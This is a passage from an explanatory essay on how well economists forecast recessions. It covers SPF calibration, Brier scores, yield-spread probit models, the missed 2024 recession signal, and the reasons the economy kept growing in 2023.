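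Early recession forecasts are often wrong because recessions are uncommon. In October of the year before, the panels raised a false alarm in only 1.6% of the years without a recession. But there were 1,153 such years, so the panels raised 18 false alarms, compared with 14 correct recession forecasts. Most of these false alarms were far off, with growth averaging 4.1 percentage points above the forecast. By October of the year itself, the average gap was down to 1.5 points, and many of the false alarms were forecasts just below zero for economies that grew slightly.

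The early calls were still informative. A recession followed 44% of the October calls, almost four times the average rate of 12%. That percentage is imprecise because there were only 32 calls.

### Why forecasts fall in small steps

Forecasters usually lowered their growth forecasts as a recession approached, but not by enough. Between April and October of the year before a recession, they lowered them in 134 of the 153 cases, and by the following April they had lowered them again in 147. Growth in recession years was on average 5.9 percentage points below the first April forecast, 4.8 points below the October forecast and 2.0 points below the second April forecast. The average forecast fell by about 1.0 point over the first six months and 2.8 points over the next six.

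The United States in 2009 is a typical case. In January 2008 the consensus forecast for 2009 was growth of about 3%. Gascon's *Professional Forecasters’ Outlook for 2023 and Caveats Based on Past Performance* reports that by December, Blue Chip forecasters expected a fall of 1.1%, and it puts the actual fall at 2.6%.

An and colleagues discuss three possible reasons for the slow adjustment. Forecasters may lack information, because data arrive late and models rarely produce large swings. They may fear for their reputations, if wrongly predicting a recession hurts them more than correctly predicting one helps them. Or they may be reluctant to accept bad news, as Nordhaus argued.

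Forecasters also missed booms, which An and colleagues defined as years in which growth was more than one standard deviation above a country's average. Even in December of a boom year, forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. These errors could come from models that pull every forecast back towards normal growth, or from a reluctance to accept news of any kind, but not from fear of wrongly announcing a recession.

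Part of the pattern, however, comes from hindsight. If researchers select years because growth turned out badly, the forecasts for those years will look too high on average, even if every forecaster used all the information available. Averaging across countries also makes the revisions look more gradual than they were. If forecasts for ten countries each drop by five points, but each in a different month, the average falls by only half a point a month.

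A better test uses all years, with and without recessions. An and colleagues found that after a one-point cut between October and April, forecasts fell by another 0.35 points on average by the following October. By Nordhaus's test, the panels underreacted. In recession years alone, the estimated further cut was only about 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Forecasts kept falling in those years, but the size of the decline had little relation to the size of the previous cut, so nobody could have predicted it without already knowing that a recession was under way.

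### The US record since 1968

The SPF panel has usually recognised American recessions once they were under way. The table shows the panel's highest estimate, during each recession, of the probability that GDP was falling in the current quarter. The first seven figures come from *Are We in a Recession?* (Scavette 2014, Philadelphia Fed), and the last comes from EconomicGreenfield.

| Recession | Highest risk of a fall in the current quarter (%) |
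|---|---|
| 1970 Q1 – 1970 Q4 | 62.1 |
| 1974 Q1 – 1975 Q1 | 88.7 |
| 1980 Q1 – 1980 Q2 | 83.6 |
| 1981 Q3 – 1982 Q4 | 86.1 |
| 1990 Q3 – 1991 Q1 | 86.4 |
| 2001 Q2 – 2001 Q4 | 81.8 |
| 2008 Q1 – 2009 Q2 | 94.4 |
| 2020 Q1 – 2020 Q2 | 98.1 |

The anxious index, which looks one quarter ahead, has given much less warning. Liow, a fund manager who reviews the whole series in *Waiting nervously for the Anxious Index*, finds that the index was only slightly above its average just before most recessions. The exception was the second half of 1979, when oil prices were soaring and the Fed had announced that it would fight inflation. The index was highest, on average, for the quarter after a recession ended.

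These are its values around the last three recessions and in two periods of alarm when no recession followed:

| SPF round | Situation | Anxious index (%) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | Quarter before the recession | 32 |
| November 2001 | Last quarter of the recession | 49 |
| February 2008 | First quarter of the recession | 43 |
| May 2008 | Second quarter of the recession | 28.7 |
| November 2008 | Fourth quarter of the recession | 74.8 |
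| February 2009 | Fifth quarter of the recession | 74.0 |
| February 2020 | Just before the lockdowns | 14.9 |
| May 2020 | During the record fall in GDP | 43.8 |
| November 2022 | No recession followed | 47.2 |
| May 2025 | No recession followed | 36.1 |

No single threshold separates the correct warnings from the false alarms. A threshold of 32%, low enough to catch the 2001 recession, would also have produced warnings in six consecutive surveys from August 2022 to November 2023 and again in May 2025. It would still have missed the 2020 recession. In February 2020, the panel lowered its estimate of the risk of a fall in real GDP in the second quarter from 20.8% to 14.9%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020).

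The 2008 recession shows that forecasters can be uncertain even in the middle of a downturn. In February the panel put the chance that GDP would fall that quarter at 47%, but its median forecast was 0.7% growth. One news report was headlined *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession*. In mid-May, more than four months into the recession, the panel put the chance of a fall in the third quarter well below 50%. A tax-and-spending stimulus may be one reason. The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth* reported that most panelists had already taken it into account in February, and that 19 of them expected it to start working in the third quarter.

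The panel did not forecast a long recession until November 2008, after Lehman Brothers had failed. It estimated that the downturn had begun in April and would last 14 months, according to The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession*. The starting date was about three months too late, but the implied end, in the second quarter of 2009, was right.

In *Can Economists Predict Recessions?*, Majerovitz (2023) analysed 55 years of SPF data for the St. Louis Fed and concluded that forecasts one quarter ahead are fairly accurate but leave a great deal of uncertainty. The table fits this conclusion, since the index usually rises in recessions but has also been above 40% when no recession was near.

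### Calibration and the Brier score

If a forecaster puts the chance of a recession at 40% and no recession follows, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Testing such probabilities takes many forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Scavette compares this to weather forecasting. If a meteorologist forecasts a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about ten of them.

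Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose GDP falls in two quarters out of ten. Forecaster A always puts the chance of a decline at 20%. Forecaster B puts it at 50% in four quarters, including the two when GDP falls, and at 0% in the other six. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts show which quarters are riskier.

The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $f_t$ and the outcome $x_t$, which is 1 if GDP falls and 0 if it doesn't:

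$$B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t - x_t)^2.$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A third forecaster, C, suspects a recession in the same four quarters as B but puts the risk at 80%.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% in every quarter | $(2\times0.8^2 + 8\times0.2^2)/10$ | 0.160 |
| B | 50% in four quarters, 0% in six | $(4\times0.5^2)/10$ | 0.100 |
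| C | 80% in four quarters, 0% in six | $(2\times0.2^2 + 2\times0.8^2)/10$ | 0.136 |

C is badly calibrated, since GDP fell in only half of the quarters for which C forecast an 80% chance of a decline. C still scores better than A, because it gains more from separating high-risk quarters from low-risk ones than it loses from overstating the risk.

In general, the score has three parts:

$$B = \bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) + \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution}.$$

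The first part depends only on $\bar{x}$, the share of quarters in which GDP falls, and equals the score of a forecaster who always gives that share as the probability of a fall. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort quarters into groups with different risks. In the example, the first part is 0.16 and B's resolution is 0.06. C has the same resolution but also has a miscalibration penalty of 0.036.

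The Brier score can mislead when the event is rare. GDP fell in only 44 of the 311 quarters with data through the end of 2024, or 14%, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Recession FAQ*. A forecaster who always gives a 14% chance of a fall in GDP would score 0.12, which looks close to the perfect score of 0 but takes no skill.

### Is the SPF panel calibrated?

Scavette grouped the panel's current-quarter probabilities from the end of 1968 to early 2014 and checked how many of the quarters fell in a recession. Combining some of his groups gives this table:

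| Stated risk of a fall in GDP | Quarters | Average stated risk | Quarters in recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 131 | 7% | 0 (0%) |
| 20–30% | 14 | 25% | 3 (21%) |
| 30–50% | 15 | 38% | 9 (60%) |
| Above 50% | 22 | 74% | 17 (77%) |

The panel overestimated the risk of recession in calm times. Its low probabilities implied about ten recession quarters among the first 131, but there were none. When it put the probability at 30–50%, it underestimated the risk, although 15 quarters are too few to be sure, and at least five more forecasts in that range in 2022 and 2023 came without a recession.

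The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the panel was estimating the risk of a fall in GDP and Scavette checked for recessions. Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, compared the two events using GDP data published about three months after each quarter. GDP fell in 14 of 21 recession quarters and in five quarters outside recessions. Even if a panel were perfectly calibrated for falls in GDP, its probabilities would therefore seem too high in calm quarters and too low in some recessions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liow finds that the anxious index gave an average 19% chance of a fall in GDP, while GDP fell in 14% of quarters.

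Scavette also found that the best cut-off for declaring a recession under way was a current-quarter risk of about 48%. This rule identified 19 of 29 recession quarters and raised only five false alarms in the other 153 quarters. It narrowly missed the first quarter of 2008, when the risk was 47.3%. Scavette chose the cut-off using the same quarters on which he tested it, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

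### How far ahead the probabilities are useful

In *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, Lahiri and Wang (2006) tested the panel's probabilities at all five horizons against actual falls in GDP. Their data run from late 1968 to mid-2004 and include 20 quarters in which GDP fell.

The skill score in the table below is the percentage by which the panel's Brier score is lower than that of a forecaster who always says 14%. The fifth column gives the false-alarm rate when the alarm threshold is set low enough to catch 90% of the declines. This is the share of growing quarters in which the alarm would also have gone off. The last column, calculated from these rates, is the share of all alarms that would have been right.

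| Horizon | Average risk stated when GDP fell | Average risk stated when it didn't | Skill score | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 56% | 14% | 36% | 16% | 47% |
| One quarter ahead | 38% | 16% | 19% | 19% | 44% |
| Two quarters ahead | 26% | 17% | 5% | 64% | 19% |
| Three quarters ahead | 19% | 17% | 0% | 81% | 15% |
| Four quarters ahead | 18% | 18% | −5% | 91% | 14% |

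The panel's forecasts for the current quarter and the next clearly distinguish quarters of decline from quarters of growth. Even so, a user who wants to catch 90% of declines has to accept that more than half of the warnings will be false. Four quarters ahead, catching 90% would mean warning of a decline almost every quarter, and those warnings would be right no more often than warnings issued at random.

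The year-ahead probabilities nevertheless passed Lahiri and Wang's statistical test of calibration, because they almost always stayed close to the long-run frequency of declines. Forecasters with no useful information about a distant quarter do best to state this average risk, which earns a respectable Brier score but gives users no new information.

The panel also reacted to misleading signals. Lahiri and Wang estimate that 61% of the variation in the current-quarter probabilities was unrelated to whether GDP fell. In half of the 20 declines, the panel never put the probability above 50%, even in the quarter when GDP fell.

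It is debatable exactly how far ahead the panel can predict declines. In 2006 Lahiri and Wang considered the forecasts for two quarters ahead borderline by most measures and useless for anyone who wanted to catch 90% of declines. In a later version, *Evaluating Probability Forecasts for GDP Declines Using Alternative Methodologies* (2012), they counted that horizon among the skilful ones but found the short-term forecasts poorly calibrated. The 20 declines fall in only six separate episodes, so a few quarters can change the conclusion. Rudebusch and Williams agree that the forecasts quickly become less informative at longer horizons. They found little if any information in those for three and four quarters ahead, where a simple model based on the yield spread did better.

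Researchers at the New York Fed found a similar limit in the probability ranges that SPF panelists give for annual growth and inflation. These panelists judged their own uncertainty reasonably well at short horizons but not beyond a year.

### Can anyone foresee a recession?

Some economists think forecasters fail because the task is nearly impossible. Gascon writes that recessions are infrequent and arise from unexpected shocks. For example, no economic data from 2019 could have revealed the coming pandemic. Lahiri and Wang suggest that two quarters ahead may be the limit for forecasting GDP, just as weather forecasters could not see more than a few days ahead. They add that economists have little chance to learn from their mistakes, because GDP figures arrive late and are repeatedly revised. There have also been only eight recessions since the SPF began.

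An and colleagues tested whether shocks fully explain the poor forecasts by leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis. The forecasts for the remaining recessions were just as bad, but other surprises, such as wars and political upheavals, could still have caused many of those recessions.

Econlib's *Lessons from a Non-Recession* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that any indicator can reliably predict recessions. If one did, the Fed would respond to its warnings by easing policy and would prevent some of the recessions, so those warnings would turn out to be false alarms. This argument may explain why forecasts a year ahead fail, but it does little to explain the misses one quarter ahead, because interest rates take several quarters to affect growth.

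These arguments excuse many misses, but not all. Forecasters in the 63 countries cut their forecasts in steps that were partly predictable from their own previous cuts, so they were not using everything they knew. Fear for their reputations is also a weaker excuse for forecasters in the SPF, because their responses are anonymous. But adjusting faster would have helped mainly after forecasts had started to fall. It would have helped little in April of the year before a recession, when the consensus forecast for the affected countries was still growth of about 3%.

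## Do other indicators and other panels do better?

A model that uses only interest rates has predicted falls in GDP three and four quarters ahead better than the SPF panel. A similar model then produced its strongest recession signal since 1982, but no recession followed. Company finance chiefs forecast growth about as well as the panel, probably because the two groups make many of the same errors.

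### From the yield spread to a probability

The yield spread is the interest rate on ten-year US government debt minus the rate on three-month Treasury bills. It is usually positive, partly because investors want extra return, called the term premium, for tying up their money. The spread tends to turn negative, or invert, when the Fed has raised short-term rates and investors expect it to cut them. Higher rates slow the economy, and the Fed usually cuts rates in recessions, so an inversion may be a warning of recession.

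Rudebusch and Williams used a probit model, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a forecast made $h$ quarters before quarter $t$, it is

$$P(\text{GDP falls in quarter } t) = N(\alpha + \beta S_{t-h-1}),$$

where $S_{t-h-1}$ is the average spread in the quarter before the forecast, and $N$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. The data determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Since $\beta$ is negative, a lower spread means a higher probability.

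The New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) applies the same method to the chance of a recession twelve months later. Its equation, estimated on data from 1959 to 2009, is

$$P = N(-0.5333 - 0.6330\,S).$$

In July 2026 the spread was 0.78 points, so the number in brackets was −1.03 and the chance of recession in July 2027 was 15.2%. A spread of zero gives a 30% chance. The chance reaches 50% only when the three-month rate is 0.84 points above the ten-year rate, so in this model a slight inversion is a warning, but recession remains less likely than not.

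### The model against the SPF panel

Rudebusch and Williams compared the two sets of forecasts for late 1968 to early 2007. For each quarter, they re-estimated the model using only the data available at the time. The panelists could have looked up the same spread before answering the survey.

The table gives Brier scores, calculated from the root mean squared errors that Rudebusch and Williams report. Lower is better.

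| Horizon | SPF, 1968–2007 | Yield spread, 1968–2007 | SPF, 1988–2007 | Yield spread, 1988–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.068 | 0.098 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| One quarter ahead | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| Two quarters ahead | 0.098 | 0.092 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| Three quarters ahead | 0.109 | 0.094 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| Four quarters ahead | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.067 | 0.048 |

The panel was more accurate for the current quarter, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. For forecasts three and four quarters ahead, the model was significantly more accurate in five of six tests over the full period. The tests used three measures of accuracy at each horizon.

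The model's forecasts were still far from precise. GDP fell in 19 of the 154 quarters, or 12%, and a forecaster who always gave that probability would have scored 0.108. Four quarters ahead, the model did about 11% better than that and the panel did 8% worse. After 1987, GDP fell in only four of 77 quarters, and always forecasting a 5% probability would have scored 0.049, about the same as the model. Much of the model's lead over the panel in those years came from the panel's excessive pessimism, since it put the risk of a fall in GDP a year ahead at about 20% throughout long expansions.

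The spread is less useful at short horizons because the Fed often cuts rates once a recession begins. The yield curve then steepens, and the model predicts growth while output is still falling.

Rudebusch and Williams call the panel's failure to use the spread a puzzle, because research on the spread's predictive power was widely known by the late 1980s. They suggest that forecasters may have underestimated the effects of monetary policy, as Ball and Croushore found for growth forecasts. Forecasters often acknowledged the yield curve's record but argued that special factors made its current signal misleading.

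### Do the best forecasters use the spread?

Several checks have supported the result. Croushore and Marsten (2015) found the conclusions of Rudebusch and Williams "robust in all dimensions". Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, extended the test to the end of 2023 and found that the spread still did relatively well at longer horizons, as did an alternative model based on financial conditions.

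In *The Yield Spread Puzzle and the Information Content of SPF Forecasts*, Lahiri, Monokroussos and Zhao (2012) tested whether the panelists were using better information than the yield spread alone. They condensed nearly 200 economic series into two summary measures. Beyond the current quarter, these measures added no significant information to that in the SPF forecasts and the spread. The spread added information to the SPF forecasts for horizons of two quarters or more, so the panel had not fully used it.

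Lahiri and colleagues then looked at the ten most accurate panelists in each quarter. The summary measures and the spread explained 38% of the variation in these forecasters' average probability four quarters ahead, compared with 2% for the whole panel. They conclude that the best forecasters do seem to use the spread.

Choosing the top ten this way could produce this result even if no forecaster used the indicator. Suppose that each quarter 30 panelists are randomly split into three groups of ten, which put the probability of a fall in GDP at 10%, 20% and 30%. If GDP falls, the ten who said 30% have the smallest errors, and if it grows, the ten who said 10% do. The average forecast of the "best" ten is therefore higher in the quarters when GDP falls, so any indicator that predicts those falls will seem to explain it. A fairer test would choose the forecasters by their past accuracy and then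 examine their next forecasts.

### The recession that the curve predicted for 2024

The US yield curve inverted in late 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years. In May 2023 the ten-year rate was more than 1.7 percentage points below the three-month rate, and the New York Fed's model put the probability of recession at 70.85%, the highest since 1982, according to Benzinga. The model estimates the chance that the economy will be in recession twelve months later, here May 2024, though news reports described the figure as the chance of a recession within a year.

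Fortune (2024) reported that by December 2024 Ryan Boyle, an economist at Northern Trust, counted the inverted yield curve among the signals that had misled forecasters. The curve had inverted in 2022, but the expansion was "still going strong".

A term-spread model's record looks worse when it is estimated with recent data included. In *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, Chinn (2026) used the spread and the short-term interest rate, and counted any probability above 33% as a recession call. Estimated on 1960–2018 data, the model caught every recession after 1960 except the pandemic one, and its false alarm was for 2024. When Chinn re-estimated it on all the data, it missed the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09 and still raised the false alarm.

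Other countries had similar experiences. Germany's yield curve inverted in December 2022, and a spread model put the probability of a German recession in 2024 at 70%, according to Econbrowser's *What Did the German Term Spread Predict for 2024?* (2026). Whether that was a false alarm depends on who dates the recession. An IMF working paper describes a "pronounced recession" in Germany in 2023–24, but neither the German Council of Economic Experts nor the Economic Cycle Research Institute, a private group that dates recessions in many countries, has declared one. Econbrowser's *The Canadian Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) reports that a model estimated on pre-pandemic data also predicted a Canadian recession for 2024, after missing the one in 2008.

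These are closer to one failure than to three. Central banks in many countries were raising rates at the same time, and the curve inverted in 2022 in seven of the eight countries studied by Chen, in *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*

### One miss in a small sample

The New York Fed's equation gave a 71% probability of recession, which left a 29% chance of no recession. The absence of a recession is therefore weak evidence against the equation, though it is stronger evidence against the popular belief that an inverted yield curve always leads to one.

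That belief never had much data behind it. The model in Chinn's first test caught seven recessions between 1960 and 2018 without a false alarm. If such signals were right only 80% of the time, seven in a row would still be correct about one time in five. The test was also easy, because the same recessions helped to determine the model's coefficients. Haubrich (2020), in *Does the Yield Curve Predict Output?*, answers that it does at some times and in certain places.

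The SPF panel was also too pessimistic, so the spread may still forecast better than the panel. Coe and Vahey's update doesn't test this because it ends before the inversion affects four-quarter forecasts. In Rudebusch and Williams's model, the four-quarter forecast for the last quarter of 2023 uses the spread from the third quarter of 2022, when it was still positive, so the inversion first affects the forecast for the first quarter of 2024.

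A rough calculation shows how much the missing quarters could matter. Over 1968–2007, the model's lead at four quarters amounts to 3.1 points of squared error, added up over all 154 quarters. Suppose that for eight quarters the model had put the risk of a fall at 60% and the panel at 40%, and GDP grew each time. The model would have lost

$$8 \times (0.6^2 - 0.4^2) = 1.6$$

points, or about half of its lead. With 70% and 35% it would have lost 2.9, nearly all of it. Either loss would be larger than the 1.4 points by which the model led in 1988–2007.

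The false alarm could erase most of the advantage the spread had built up over decades, though it doesn't refute the earlier finding. The claim that the spread beats professional forecasters a year ahead is much less secure than it was in 2008.

### Could another indicator have prevented the false alarm?

Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026), which Chinn posted in October, lists several explanations. The relationship may have changed after 2020, the term premium may have behaved differently, the model may leave out something important, or chance may explain why no recession occurred. Chinn and Laurent Ferrara tested most of these by adding variables to the model.

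Controlling for the term premium made little difference in the United States. Adding the expected change in unemployment, along with a different short-term rate, brought the recession probability for 2024 below Chinn and Ferrara's 40% threshold, but the model then missed the 2008–09 recession. The debt-service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, worked best. It raised the proportion of variation explained from 0.26 to 0.57 and removed the false alarm for 2024. With only data from before 2020, the model with the ratio still signalled the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09 and gave no signal for 2024.

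That last test is the most persuasive, because the coefficients could not reflect the fact that the predicted recession never came. Economists had also proposed the debt-service ratio as a predictor before 2022. But Chinn and Ferrara chose it knowing that the simpler model had failed, and the US has had only four recessions since 1990 on which to test it.

The evidence from other countries is mixed. Chinn and Ferrara found that the ratio removes the false alarm for Germany but not for Canada. Chen estimated models on data through 2021 and tested them on data from 2022 to early 2026. The ratio improved the Brier score in five of eight countries, including Canada, but worsened it in Germany, where it substantially raised the predicted risk. The effect of the ratio evidently depends on the sample and the specification.

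Chen's result for the United States is also weaker evidence than it seems. No US recession occurred in the test period, so any variable that lowered the predicted probabilities would have improved the score, even one that would have made the forecasts miss a real recession.

In an earlier attempt to fix the model, a 2007 Federal Reserve Board paper found that adding credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with the government, dramatically reduced false positives. In 2006, for example, the yield curve signalled a high risk of recession, while the model with credit spreads showed a very small risk, in line with investors' views. But the economy peaked in December 2007, so the curve's warning looks better now than it did when the paper appeared.

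*Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities* (2022), a Chicago Fed article, discusses the near-term forward spread, which uses a different part of the yield curve. This spread is the gap between the current three-month rate and the rate that market prices imply for six quarters later. Engstrom and Sharpe (2019) found that it predicted economic activity better than long-term spreads did. The near-term spread measures expected rate cuts more directly, because a ten-year yield also depends on what investors think will happen long after the next recession.

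Hathhorn, Jackson and Owyang (2026), in *Does Uncertainty Really Predict Recessions?*, found that adding measures of uncertainty to a set of financial variables also improved recession forecasts made with real-time data. *Nowcasting Recession Risk* uses financial conditions to estimate whether a downturn is already under way. Its model identifies downturns about as well as the SPF panel and recognises expansions more accurately, which fits the panel's tendency to overstate the risk in calm times.

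### Company finance chiefs

In *The Wisdom of the Crowd?*, Meyer, Mihaylov, Navarrete and Weitz of the Atlanta Fed found that the consensus forecast of company finance chiefs is about as accurate as the SPF panel's. Individually, the finance chiefs make larger errors than the professionals, and they disagree with one another three times as much.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each person's error has a part that everyone shares, such as failing to foresee a war, and an individual part that is independent of everyone else's. If the shared part has a standard deviation of $c$ and the individual part $d$, the average of $N$ forecasts has a typical error of

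$$\sqrt{c^2 + \frac{d^2}{N}}.$$

A larger panel reduces only the second term. In the table, both groups have the same shared error, but the finance chiefs' individual errors are three times as large. All errors are in percentage points.

| Group | Shared error | Individual error | Typical error of one forecaster | Average of 30 | Average of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
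| Finance chiefs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 1.52 | 1.50 |

A single finance chief is much less accurate than a single professional, but the two groups' averages are almost equally accurate. Merging the groups wouldn't help, because the error they share would remain. If each group instead had its own shared error of 1.5 points, independent of the other's, averaging the two large panels would reduce the typical error to about 1.1 points.

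Meyer and colleagues drew random groups of different sizes from the same quarter's survey to estimate how quickly real errors shrink as the group grows. The consensus error fell with an elasticity of −0.17, so doubling the group reduced the error by about 11%. If individual errors had been fully independent, doubling the group would have reduced it by 29%.

The same reasoning applies to combining a panel with an indicator. A yield-spread model should help most when its errors differ from the panel's. In 2022 and 2023, both predicted too much weakness, at least partly in response to the Fed's rate rises, so their agreement was weaker evidence of a coming recession than two independent warnings would have been.

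### Correcting the average

Simple averages of forecasts are often more accurate than averages that give more weight to forecasters with better past performance. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, propose keeping the average and correcting it for its last error. If a mistake shared by forecasters usually lasts more than one quarter, the last error helps predict the next one.

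Their rule adds half of the latest error to the new forecast. They illustrate it with two methods of forecasting air travel in 1953, which had mean squared errors of 196 and 188. Averaging the two reduced the figure to 150, and the correction reduced it to 103. Adding about half of the latest error also often made the SPF's mean forecasts more accurate, including in samples covering the financial crisis and the pandemic.

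Here is the rule applied to the SPF's median current-quarter growth forecasts for 2023. Panelists know the previous error when they answer, so they could have made the same correction themselves.

| Quarter | Forecast (%) | Previous error | Corrected forecast (%) | First BEA estimate (%) | Original error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.6 | +1.9 | 1.55 | 1.1 | +0.5 | −0.45 |
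| 2023 Q2 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1.25 | 2.4 | +1.4 | +1.15 |
| 2023 Q3 | 1.9 | +1.4 | 2.6 | 4.9 | +3.0 | +2.3 |
| 2023 Q4 | 1.3 | +3.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The average size of the error falls from 1.7 to 1.1 points. This is a favourable year for the rule because the errors were all in the same direction. After the third quarter of 2020, when growth was 14 points above the August forecast, the rule would have added seven points to the next forecast, even though much of the reopening had already happened.

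The correction also does little for early recession warnings. Liu and Vasnev found that its benefits largely disappeared at the four-quarter horizon, where the SPF panel most needs help. Croushore used changes in monetary policy, instead of past errors, to try to correct forecasts of growth over the next year, but these attempts also failed.

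## Why did the predicted 2023 recession not arrive?

The US economy probably kept growing in 2023 largely because supply recovered and more people were available to work, so output could rise while inflation fell. Government spending and cheap fixed-rate debt may have helped too, but the available estimates don't fully account for the growth. A sensible forecast can turn out wrong, so the absence of a recession doesn't show that the forecasts were unreasonable. In November 2022 forecasters had good reasons to put the risk of a negative quarter near one half, but weaker reasons to put the chance of a recession within 12 months above 60%.

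### How much damage should the rate rises have done?

In *Remarks on "Monetary policy transmission to real activity" and the recent experience* (2025), Fed governor Michelle Bowman roughly estimated how rate rises affect GDP, using the average of four models. On that average, an unexpected one-point rise in the federal funds rate lowers GDP by up to 0.4% after about 18 months. An unexpected rise as large as the 5.25-point increase of 2022–23 would lower it by about 2%.

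That doesn't have to mean a recession. If GDP normally grows by 2% a year and higher rates take away 2% over two years, it still grows by about 1% a year. Ball and Croushore's older estimate of the effect is nearly three times as large and would imply a slump, though it refers to the real interest rate. Forecasters could therefore disagree about whether the tightening alone would cause a recession just because they used different models.

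Some of the slowdown came before 2023. As mortgage rates rose by more than three percentage points in 2022, housing investment fell by more than 16%, and GDP grew by only 1.3% over the four quarters. GDP then grew by about 2.9% over the four quarters of 2023, according to the first estimates. The SPF's November medians had implied 0.8%, which leaves about two percentage points of growth to explain.

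### Recovering supply and cheaper energy

A recovery in supply lowers inflation and raises output, as happened in 2023, whereas weaker demand tends to lower both. *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era* (Romer and Romer, 2026) reports that twelve-month inflation on the Fed's preferred measure fell from 6.7% in September 2022 to 2.8% in December 2023, while unemployment rose only from 3.5% to 3.8%.

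Falling oil prices were part of this recovery. In an interview with Thompson (2023), the Harvard economist Jason Furman recalled that people had thought oil might reach $150 or $175 a barrel after Russia invaded Ukraine. Instead, the price fell back to its pre-pandemic level or lower. Furman was offering commentary and did not estimate how much this added to growth.

Other countries provide a better test. *Successful vs. Failed Disinflations* (Neely and Cole, 2026) compares more than 100 periods of falling inflation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. All 25 economies in the sample raised short-term interest rates in 2022, but the disinflations of 2022–24 came with essentially no loss of output on average. Mortgage terms and immigration differ a lot among these countries, so a shared cause, such as recovering supply, more likely explains why they generally avoided deep recessions.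 Conditions specific to the United States may explain why it grew faster than the euro area.

The Fed may deserve some credit for the painless fall in inflation, but Romer and Romer consider this very hard to establish. Inflation began to fall clearly around August 2022, soon enough after the first rate rises for monetary policy to have contributed. However, the Fed's toughest statements didn't noticeably lower the inflation that financial markets expected, and in standard models such a tightening has only a small effect on inflation in the short run.

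### Savings and government budgets

American households had a lot of money in the bank when rates began to rise. Bowman reports that their deposits grew by nearly $4 trillion between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. Governments had sent them stimulus payments, and the pandemic had limited what they could buy. Many pessimists expected spending to drop sharply once the extra savings ran out.

In *Economic pessimists' bet on a 2023 recession failed*, Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz (2023), economists at the consultancy BCG, reject the idea that households were running down a stock of cash. They point out that households were still saving 3.8% of their income in late 2023. But accumulated savings can raise spending even while households continue to save. A household that would normally save 7% of its income, but saves 3.8% because it has money in the bank, spends an extra 3.2% of its income.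 Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz attribute the low saving rate to high household wealth, but the rate alone is consistent with either explanation.

Fiscal policy also gave growth what Bowman calls a meaningful boost in 2023, partly through state and local spending, after the end of pandemic aid had slowed the economy in 2022. The federal deficit rose to nearly 6% of GDP, which is unusual during an expansion. Furman thought continuing fiscal support was the most important reason for the economy's strength. However, the deficit is only a rough measure of that support, because it also grows when tax receipts fall. Bowman gives no figure for the effect on growth.

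### Debt at old interest rates

A rise in interest rates hurts existing borrowers only when their own rates go up. Many American households refinanced their mortgages during the pandemic, and by 2022 nearly 70% of outstanding mortgages had a rate below 4%. Companies also refinanced their bonds, and in 2020–21 the share of medium-grade corporate bonds due within three years fell to its lowest level in nearly 20 years.

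Sagnanert and Zhou, in *U.S. 30-year mortgage predominance doesn't seem to delay impact of Fed rate*, measured how much fixed-rate mortgages protected US homeowners. Between late 2021 and September 2023, the rate on new US mortgages rose by about four percentage points, but the average rate on existing ones rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. In Australia and Finland, where most mortgages have variable or short-term fixed rates, the average rate on existing mortgages rose by almost three points. On a $300,000 mortgage, an increase of 0.25 points adds $750 a year in interest, and an increase of three points adds $9,000.

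If this protection had kept the economy growing, consumers should have cut back more in countries where mortgage costs rose quickly. Retail sales fell further there, but total consumption, which includes services, was no weaker. Sagnanert and Zhou got the same result after controlling for fixed differences between countries and for regional trends. They call their evidence tentative, and with so few countries, other shocks could easily hide a moderate effect. Still, the result casts doubt on part of the explanation in Axios' *Why the U.S. economy is so immune to rate hikes* (2023), which credited fixed-rate household and company debt with protecting the economy.

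Fixed rates could also have just delayed the recession, but the economy was still growing in 2026, so the delay would have to be very long. The Fed cut rates by 1.75 percentage points between September 2024 and December 2025, which would have made any delayed downturn milder.

High mortgage rates even helped homebuilders. Owners with low-rate mortgages didn't want to sell and borrow again at higher rates, so more buyers turned to newly built houses, and housing investment began to recover in 2023.

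### More workers

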